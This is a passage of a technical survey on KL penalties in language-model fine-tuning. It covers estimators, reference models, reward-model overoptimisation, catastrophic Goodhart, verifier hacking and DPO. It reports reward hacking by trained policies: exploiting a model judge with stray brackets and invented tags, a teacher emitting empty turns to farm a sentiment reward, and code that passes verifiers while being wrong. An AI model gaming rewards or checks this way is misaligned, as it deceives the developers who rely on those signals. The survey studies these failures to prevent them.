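The guarantee covers every bounded score, including ones nobody thought to measure, but it is useful only when the KL is small. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer restricts anything. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at its tokens, so a policy that differs from the reference model by only 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. The bound also applies only to the prompts on which the developer measured the KL.

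### Estimating the KL from samples

An exact KL would require a sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from the responses that the policy samples. The log-ratio of a response splits into one term per token:

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = Σ log(π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)/π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)).

Both models score the same text, and the code subtracts one log-probability from the other at each position. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of turning these numbers into an estimate. With ρ = π_ref/π for a sampled token, they are

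k1 = −log ρ, k2 = ½(log ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the policy assigns each a probability of 0.5 while the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL is then 0.144.

| Estimator | If the first token comes up | If the second token comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
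| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The k1 estimator is unbiased but has high variance, and it is often negative although the true KL never is. The k2 estimator squares the logarithm, which removes the negative values but introduces some bias. The k3 estimator adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy, so it introduces no bias, and it offsets much of the variance in k1.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 had a bias of 25%, while k3 remained unbiased and varied slightly less than k2.

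All this assumes that the policy produced the tokens. PyTorch, the machine-learning library, includes k3 in its tools for language models, and its *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k3 estimates neither KL on tokens from any other source. A developer therefore can't use k3 on the responses in a preference dataset to measure the policy's distance from the reference model.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which reduces variance by replacing part of the random sampling with an exact average. This is practical because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, not just the one it samples.

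### In the reward or in the loss

After choosing an estimator, the developer has to decide whether to put the estimate in the reward or the loss. InstructGPT used the older arrangement, in which the code subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, popularised adding the estimate to the loss, so that the code differentiates it. The two arrangements have different gradients, although they look interchangeable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the difference in detail.

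A change in the model's parameters affects an average over its own samples in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate on each response, and it changes how often each response comes up. The correct gradient includes both effects:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π(y)], where K is the estimate for a whole response.

The gradient includes only the first part if K is in the loss, and only the second if K is in the reward. For k1, the first part averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise and applies no penalty on average.

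With k3 in the loss, the average gradient at each token is −E[ρ · ∇log π]. The policy's probabilities cancel, leaving −Σ π_ref · ∇log π, which is the gradient of forward KL. A developer who sets up GRPO this way thinks the penalty is on reverse KL but gets one that mostly punishes the policy for dropping what the reference model would have written. The difference matters when the danger is that the policy will adopt a new response. In the toy case with single-token responses, k3 in the loss at β = 4 leads to a policy that answers C 56% of the time, compared with 1% under the intended objective, and the true reward falls to 0.40.

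The k3 estimator does worse in the reward, where the extra ρ contributes the forward-KL gradient with its sign reversed. The penalty therefore partly rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with each combination.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
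| k1 in the loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths tested and Llama at three. Models trained with unbiased gradients also performed better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. The reward came from a program that checks the final answer, so there was no mis-scored response like C for the policy to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence about stability, but it does not test how well each version protects against a faulty reward model.

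Unlike k3, the k2 estimator, which Shah and colleagues left out, has a biased value but a correct gradient for the KL at a single token. When k2 is used in the loss, this gradient is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the two estimators, using k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient. Over a whole response, the token-by-token gradient still omits an early token's effect on which later tokens come up and how far the two models differ on them. Using k1 in the reward accounts for this effect.

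None of these results fully holds when an older copy of the policy writes the responses, as happens in many training systems to save time. Every version of the penalty then has a biased gradient, although *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that k2 is generally less biased than the others. Weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy can correct for the mismatch, but these weights vary wildly when responses are hundreds of tokens long. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still help stabilise such training despite the bias.

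### When the reference model is wrongly certain

The penalty relies on the reference model's probabilities for every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the demonstrations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in simulated robot control, a reference policy's probabilities can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. The reference policies were neural networks fitted to expert demonstrations, and they output a bell curve over possible movements. The curves should have widened to reflect greater uncertainty in situations the expert never met, but they narrowed almost to a point.

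For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the KL is d²/(2σ²). If d is 0.1, shrinking σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the KL from 0.5 to 50. The gradient grows in the same proportion and pulls the policy back towards a movement that may be poor. Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by reducing a reference's variance while keeping its mean prediction fixed. The KL and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or collapsed.

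Neither rewarding the reference for spreading probability over more actions nor averaging several networks prevented the narrowing. A lower limit on the variance kept the numbers finite but did not make them informative. The successful remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a door-opening task, references with identical mean predictions led to success rates of at most 20% when they used the networks' variances and nearly 100% when they used the Gaussian process's.

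Language models sample from a finite vocabulary, so the damage is milder. If the reference model gives a good token a probability of one in a million, a policy that always uses that token incurs a penalty of β · 13.8, compared with β · 4.6 if the probability were one in a hundred. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the inverse probability, not the square of the distance. But SFT for many epochs on a small set of demonstrations could well produce such false certainty, and the penalty would then hold the policy to the reference model's mistakes as firmly as to what it learned from the demonstrations.

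### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference limits total drift, but it also limits improvement if the best answers are far from the starting policy. An alternative is to periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. If each round of training reached its exact optimum, n rounds at strength β would give the same policy as a single round at β/n, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizes them. In the toy case, four rounds at β = 4 would give C a probability of 90%.

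Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model could beat keeping it fixed at every KL penalty weight β they tried. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. With resets, the share of summaries that the reward model preferred to the human-written ones rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters. The share also rose for two of the three other models and stayed at about 82% for the third.

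A smaller β did not reproduce the gain, so Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path that training takes. In a long round, the policy settles in a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely change the score, and they found that the reward model was more accurate there. The benefit only partly carried over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models, slightly worse for the next, and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

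He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original reference and add a second penalty, for distance from the current policy π_t. Their total penalty is

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where π₀ is the starting model and α sets the balance. This is equivalent, up to a term that doesn't involve π, to one penalty towards a blended reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), which follows the policy as it learns. Standard training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also keeps each update small, by capping how much it can gain from changing a token's probability, but as a separate limit and not as part of the same trade-off.

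The full method, DAR, turns the combined objective into SFT on the policy's own responses, with larger weights for better ones. The experiments started from Qwen2-7B and used scores from a larger language model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
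|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summaries, and it has almost no lead on harmlessness. The margin was also small in the test closest to the fixed-dataset setting, where a reward model fitted to human preferences provided the scores. DAR won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model in that test, while the best alternative won 52.3%.

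The blended reference constrains the final policy less than it appears to. If training repeats until the policy stops changing, π and π_t are the same, and solving for that policy gives π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/(αβ)), the ordinary solution with strength αβ in place of β. The second penalty therefore slows each step but does not limit how far the policy eventually moves. With α = 0.25 and β = 4, the toy policy would change slowly at first and still end up answering C about 90% of the time. He and colleagues report that DAR gets more reward for a given KL than competing methods do, but for DAR they measure that KL from the blended reference, which tilts the comparison in its favor. When they set α to 0, removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

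### Who still uses the penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams (both 2025) dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. The stated reason is that the penalty slows training and keeps the policy from moving far enough from the base model. Ackermann and colleagues name the Kimi team (2025) among those that kept it, for stability.

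Their own experiments suggest when it is safe to drop the KL penalty. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. In the other, a small language model with access to the true solution judged correctness instead. They tested the KL penalty and, as a replacement for it, gradient regularisation, which penalises large training gradients and so steers the policy towards flat regions of the training objective. The table gives accuracy on test problems, in percent.

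| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger model's. When a model judged the answers and there was no penalty, the smaller policy learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger policy's real accuracy fell almost to zero. A reward model fitted to a fixed preference dataset is much more like the judge than the program, so the success of penalty-free recipes in mathematics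 is a weak argument for dropping the penalty with such a reward model. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, where the score came from a fitted reward model, the KL penalty raised the largest model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. Gradient regularisation, which has no reference model in its objective, reached 59.2%.

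## Reward hacking that the KL penalty does not stop

In Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a fitted reward model, the KL penalty raised win rates. Measuring how much exploitable error it left behind is harder, because it requires knowing the true quality of a policy's responses throughout training, at many penalty strengths. Most projects cannot afford that much human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the human judges with a second reward model.

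### A reward model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, as true quality. Given two responses from the policy, the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 such labels, held out a tenth, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores, both shifted so that the starting policy averages 0.

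They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it still defines a policy, whose KL from the original is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the original policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses gives the formula. With n = 1,000 the KL is 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it is 10.0. The derivation assumes that draws never repeat or tie. If a policy always wrote the same response, best-of-n would not change it, but the formula would still give a positive KL. Long responses rarely repeat,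 so the error should usually be small.

In the toy case, best-of-n first helps and then hurts as n grows. The reward model scores response C at 10 although its true reward is 0, and the reference model writes C once in a thousand samples.

| n | KL by the formula | Chance of returning C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.996 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.905 |
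| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.368 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | nearly 100% | 0.000 |

At n = 4, best-of-n beats the 0.912 that the best KL penalty achieved. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it multiplies a response's probability by at most n, however inflated the score is. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

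### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows simple curves in d, the square root of the KL. With a and b for the fitted constants,

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The constant a measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and b measures how soon the improvement gives way to decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL, while the reinforcement-learning curve returns at about 7.4 times its peak's KL. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fit.

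Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows different amounts of improvement or damage under the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare them.

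With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training for four epochs instead of one on a fixed set of comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

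The curves also give a rough estimate of how much gold score a developer loses by not collecting new labels. If the developer split the same total d into k equal rounds and refitted the reward model on fresh comparisons in each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

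### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much like stopping an unpenalised run sooner. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. This happens because the penalised objective favours the highest proxy score at each distance and does not include the gold score.

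They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. PPO limits each update, which slows the growth in KL even without an explicit penalty. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the penalty did.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the equivalence with early stopping. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves in DPO. However, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still helped in their tests on general instructions. With 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate was 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it. With 0.5 billion, the unpenalised policy ended at 12.8%, the same as before training. If the penalty only acted like early stopping, stopping every run early should have closed more of the gap between penalised and unpenalised runs. One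 possible reason the penalty still helped is that they made a single update per batch of responses, so PPO's built-in limit on updates did not also constrain the policy.

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out labeling error, because the gold model's labels agree perfectly with the gold model. Human labels may not match what people want. The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture, so their errors may resemble each other more than a reward model's errors resemble a person's.

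### Rare responses with enormous scores

Gao and colleagues' policies had to move some distance from the starting model before quality fell. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under one condition a policy can get an arbitrarily high score from the learned reward model with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

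They write the learned score as true reward plus error. The condition is that the error, and with it the learned score, is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A policy can then copy the reference model almost always and very rarely write a response with an extremely high score. The table gives two such policies. Its last column assumes that true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, in which case a given KL can raise average true reward by at most √(2·KL).

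| Rare behaviour | KL (nats) | Gain in average learned score | Most that average true reward can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 response in 100 scores above 1,000 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 1 response in 100,000 scores above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

As the hack becomes rarer and more extreme, the learned gain stays at 15 while the KL shrinks towards zero. KL weights the logarithm of the probability ratio by how often the hack occurs, and when the reward has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows too slowly to compensate for the rarity. A chi-squared penalty on the same two policies would rise from about 100,000 to 100 million. The usual penalised objective also fails, because its exact solution divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, which is infinite for every β when the tail is heavy.

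With a *light-tailed* score, the trick fails. If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the first policy has a KL of 9.9 nats and the second has a KL of 10.0, each for a gain of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails in general, the possible gain in average score shrinks to zero as the KL does. They also show that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without bound. For example, if both are normal, with variance 4 for the error and 1 for true reward, a fifth of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true reward, however far optimisation goes.

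The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary penalised training would raise both the score and the KL, which could let true reward rise too. They expect the failure when developers cap the KL or keep adjusting the penalty to reach a target KL. The cap limits how much true reward can improve, so increasingly extreme hacks become the easiest way to raise the score further.

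### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter responses from Llama 7B-chat. Plots against normal and exponential distributions and the Hill estimator (which converges if the tail is heavy) mostly suggested that the reward distributions have light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier, though random tokens are unlike anything a policy would write.

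Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring text directly, with a method that attackers use to get around a model's safety training. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They found no catastrophic hack with a small KL divergence in these models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't exclude one. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence about the error, since two heavy tails could cancel, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unusual.

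If reward models have light tails, the theorem about independent errors seems to contradict the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because text that earns an undeserved score may have features people dislike. The toy case is an extreme example, with only three scores and effectively no tail, but all the error belongs to a response worth nothing. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward either. If the error varies only among mediocre responses, they get the highest scores, and further optimisation can't raise the policy's true reward above that range.

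Capping the learned score would rule out the heavy-tail failure, and many researchers who train agents on games already clip rewards to between −1 and 1. A cap does harm when large differences in reward are real, as in a trading system that needs to distinguish an ordinary loss from a ruinous one. It also doesn't correct errors within the capped range.

### What a predictive model cannot rule out

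Kwa and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines the reference model instead. Developers trust this model because it learned to predict people who would never do certain things. But a model that predicts these people well may still give those things some probability, and the KL penalty measures distance from the model rather than from the people.

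Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.005. The model still predicts the demonstrators very well, with a forward KL of only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the demonstrators, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

Cohen and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for an ideal predictor to keep such probabilities above zero. They analyse Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis about the demonstrators has a counterpart that makes identical predictions until some event E first occurs, then switches to a policy that maximises reward. If describing E and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the counterpart starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's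 weight. Data can't reduce that fraction until E happens. After E, a policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the predictor over its whole remaining lifetime. For Δ = 20, this bound is about 14 nats.

More demonstrations barely help. As they accumulate, they come to include simple events that were once unprecedented, so the next E needs a longer description, but that length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Rudner and colleagues found the opposite fault in robot control, where reference policies were too certain in unfamiliar situations. A reference model can apparently fail either by excluding good behaviour it has not seen or by giving bad behaviour too small a KL penalty.

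### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, generated both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning adjusted only the teacher. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. At some strengths it no longer restrained the teacher once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, and at others the teacher never learned anything. They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL over the whole conversation, and trained teachers with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

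The 20-nat teacher learned to produce empty turns. The student then did the same, and the classifier rated its empty turns as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5 each time. The teacher used most of its KL at the start to establish this pattern, since a base model that sees several empty turns predicts more of them. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewarded turns into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat teacher used nearly all its KL budget on the same strategy but could not sustain the pattern as reliably.

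GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, empty turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. This is evidence against setting KL limits per token when one early choice can determine everything after it.

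A policy that always makes a particular event happen, and otherwise follows the reference model, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from that model, where p is the event's probability under the model. A limit of ten nats therefore allows any behaviour the model shows at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even one in 22,000 of the conversations the training data is drawn from. They take the result as a sign that the model overestimates the probability of simple patterns, though they did not count such conversations.

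The theorem has a serious weakness, which the paper acknowledges. Solomonoff induction is very different from any trained network, and the network might give a reward-seeking switch too low a probability for any realistic KL budget to allow it. The experiment doesn't settle this. Silence is easy to describe whether or not it earns the most reward, so the claimed link between high reward and short descriptions remains untested. The reference was also a raw base model trained on web text, not one fine-tuned on demonstrations of good teaching. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a budget that looks small can allow a lasting change in behaviour if the new behaviour is simple enough for the model to continue.

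### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The reference then uses 0.6 and 0.1, and refers the choice to a person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

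If the set includes the correct hypothesis, the reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy's KL from the reference is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. The reference then also gives zero probability to any action the demonstrators would never take, so no policy with a finite KL from the reference can take that action.

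Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also needs someone to ask when the hypotheses disagree. A developer with only a fixed dataset has nobody to ask, so the policy would have to decline to answer in those cases, which could be most of the time on unfamiliar prompts.

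### When the reference model already cheats

The arguments so far concern behaviour that the reference model rarely shows. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a reference model that already exploits the reward fairly often. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. A *hack* is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

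Moya and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality to the probability of hacking. If the reference model hacks 30% of the time and the KL is 0.02 nats, the policy's rate is between 20% and 40%, but the bound doesn't determine whether the rate rose or fell. A small KL therefore guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the reference model's rate is low.

The verifier gives a correct response and a hack the same reward of 1, so the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same for any β. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, hacks 30% of the time, and writes rejected responses otherwise, the correct and hacking rates both rise to about 40% with β = 1 and approach 50% with β = 0.1.

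Actual training can do much worse because it changes shared parameters step by step. Even if each of the three kinds of response has its own adjustable score, the more common of the two accepted kinds becomes even more common relative to the other. In a network, whatever helps the model tell correct responses from rejected ones may also make hacks more likely.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Because they designed the task to make cheating easy and taught the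 model to cheat beforehand, these figures show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

When Moya and colleagues instead checked during training whether accepted responses were actually correct, and used the results to discourage hacks, 97.2% of test responses were correct. Checking a random quarter of the accepted responses still gave 95.2%. They also prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary for a general guarantee. If the labels "correct" and "hack" were swapped on every accepted response, the verifier's decisions would stay the same, and so would the whole training record. Any rule based on that record alone, including the KL penalty, would therefore make the same updates. But an update that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other. The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing else about correctness, which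 is rarely quite true. For example, a developer who knows that copying the hint is cheating can already rule out one of the two labellings.

### Penalising the gradient instead

The gradient regularisation that Ackermann and colleagues tested maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average learned score, ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ the strength of the penalty. To estimate the gradient of the extra term, the code moves the parameters slightly along ∇J, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and compares the two. In their mathematics runs this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

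True quality should not change abruptly between nearly identical responses, so a sharp spike in the learned score is probably an error. Suppose two such responses differ by at most 0.2 in true reward but by more than 3 in learned score. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that one response has over a 95% chance of being preferred, when the true chance is at most 55%. If 10% of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's average loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least 0.03. Flat regions contain fewer such pairs. The proof applies to policies that sample points in a continuous space from a normal distribution, and it is unclear what "nearby" should mean for text, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental.

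On general instructions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by more than six percentage points for the largest model but by only 1.6 points for the two smaller ones. In three runs with the middle-sized model, each using a different reward model, its advantage was greatest when the reward model was least accurate. With the most accurate reward model, resetting the reference did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

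Gradient regularisation also helped when a program checked answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with it and to 54.8% without it. On the types of problem that the starting model solved less than 20% of the time, the unregularised policy's accuracy fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while the regularised policy's rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

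The toy case suggests how the method can work without any information that C is bad. If each response has its own logit and γ = 1, gradient ascent from the reference model stops with C at about 3% and A at 97%, for a true reward of 0.97. The objective is still highest when the policy always answers C, where the gradient and the penalty are both zero. But to get there, the policy would have to pass through a mix of A and C in similar amounts, where the gradient is very large, and the penalty prevents this. With γ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to stop the policy, which ends up at C.

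The method therefore misses regions that are flat but wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, although they did not encounter one in their experiments. Moya and colleagues describe the extreme case, a verifier that accepts every response. The gradient is then zero from the start, so the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. In a small simulated task with a neural-network policy, they found that hacking increased under gradient regularisation, as it did with no correction. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a language model as judge, the gradient rose as reward hacking began. A rising gradient is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute to monitor, but it would not reveal a policy that has already settled into a flat region where the reward is wrong.

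## Direct preference optimisation and its weak constraint

Most of the methods so far train the policy on its own responses, scored by a reward model or a program. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs alone, using a loss derived from the KL-penalised objective. It needs no new responses or scores, so it takes less compute and is convenient for a fixed dataset, but training no longer measures how far the policy's own responses have moved from the reference model's.

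### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

For the best policy π* under the KL penalty, the earlier solution gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute the normalising constant Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels in that difference. Let y_w be the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, and define the margin

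m = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

The predicted chance that a judge prefers y_w is then σ(βm), and DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βm) over the pairs. This is the reward-model loss with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the score, so the policy is also an *implicit* reward model.

The derivation assumes that every response's reward is known, but a fixed dataset gives information only about reward differences within labelled pairs. In the earlier toy case, only response A has any true value. Suppose the dataset contains one pair, with A preferred to B, and β = 1. The table compares the reference model with three policies.

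| Policy | A | B | C | Margin | DPO loss | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Shifts B to A | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.74 | 0.162 | 0.05 | 0.980 |
| Shifts A and B to C | 0.098 | 0.0019 | 0.9001 | 1.74 | 0.162 | 5.9 | 0.098 |
| Abandons A and B | 0.0098 | 0.00001 | 0.99019 | 4.68 | 0.009 | 6.8 | 0.010 |

The policy that shifts probability from A and B to C gives A and B each a tenth of the probability they have under the policy above it. Both log-ratios fall by 2.3, so the margin stays at 1.74 and the loss doesn't change. The policy that abandons A and B has the lowest loss, although it almost always gives an answer that nobody judged.

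Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss stays exactly the same when the penalty in the original objective covers only the responses in the dataset and leaves every other response unconstrained. The loss therefore can't enforce the full KL penalty, although developers usually describe it as if it did.

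Contradictory labels leave the policy just as free to move probability to unlabelled responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of two responses, each preferred to the other once, and a third that nobody compared. The loss is lowest when the margin between the two labelled responses is zero, and a policy can keep the margin at zero while reducing the probability of both to almost nothing. They also trained a small recurrent network with SFT on one short sequence, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

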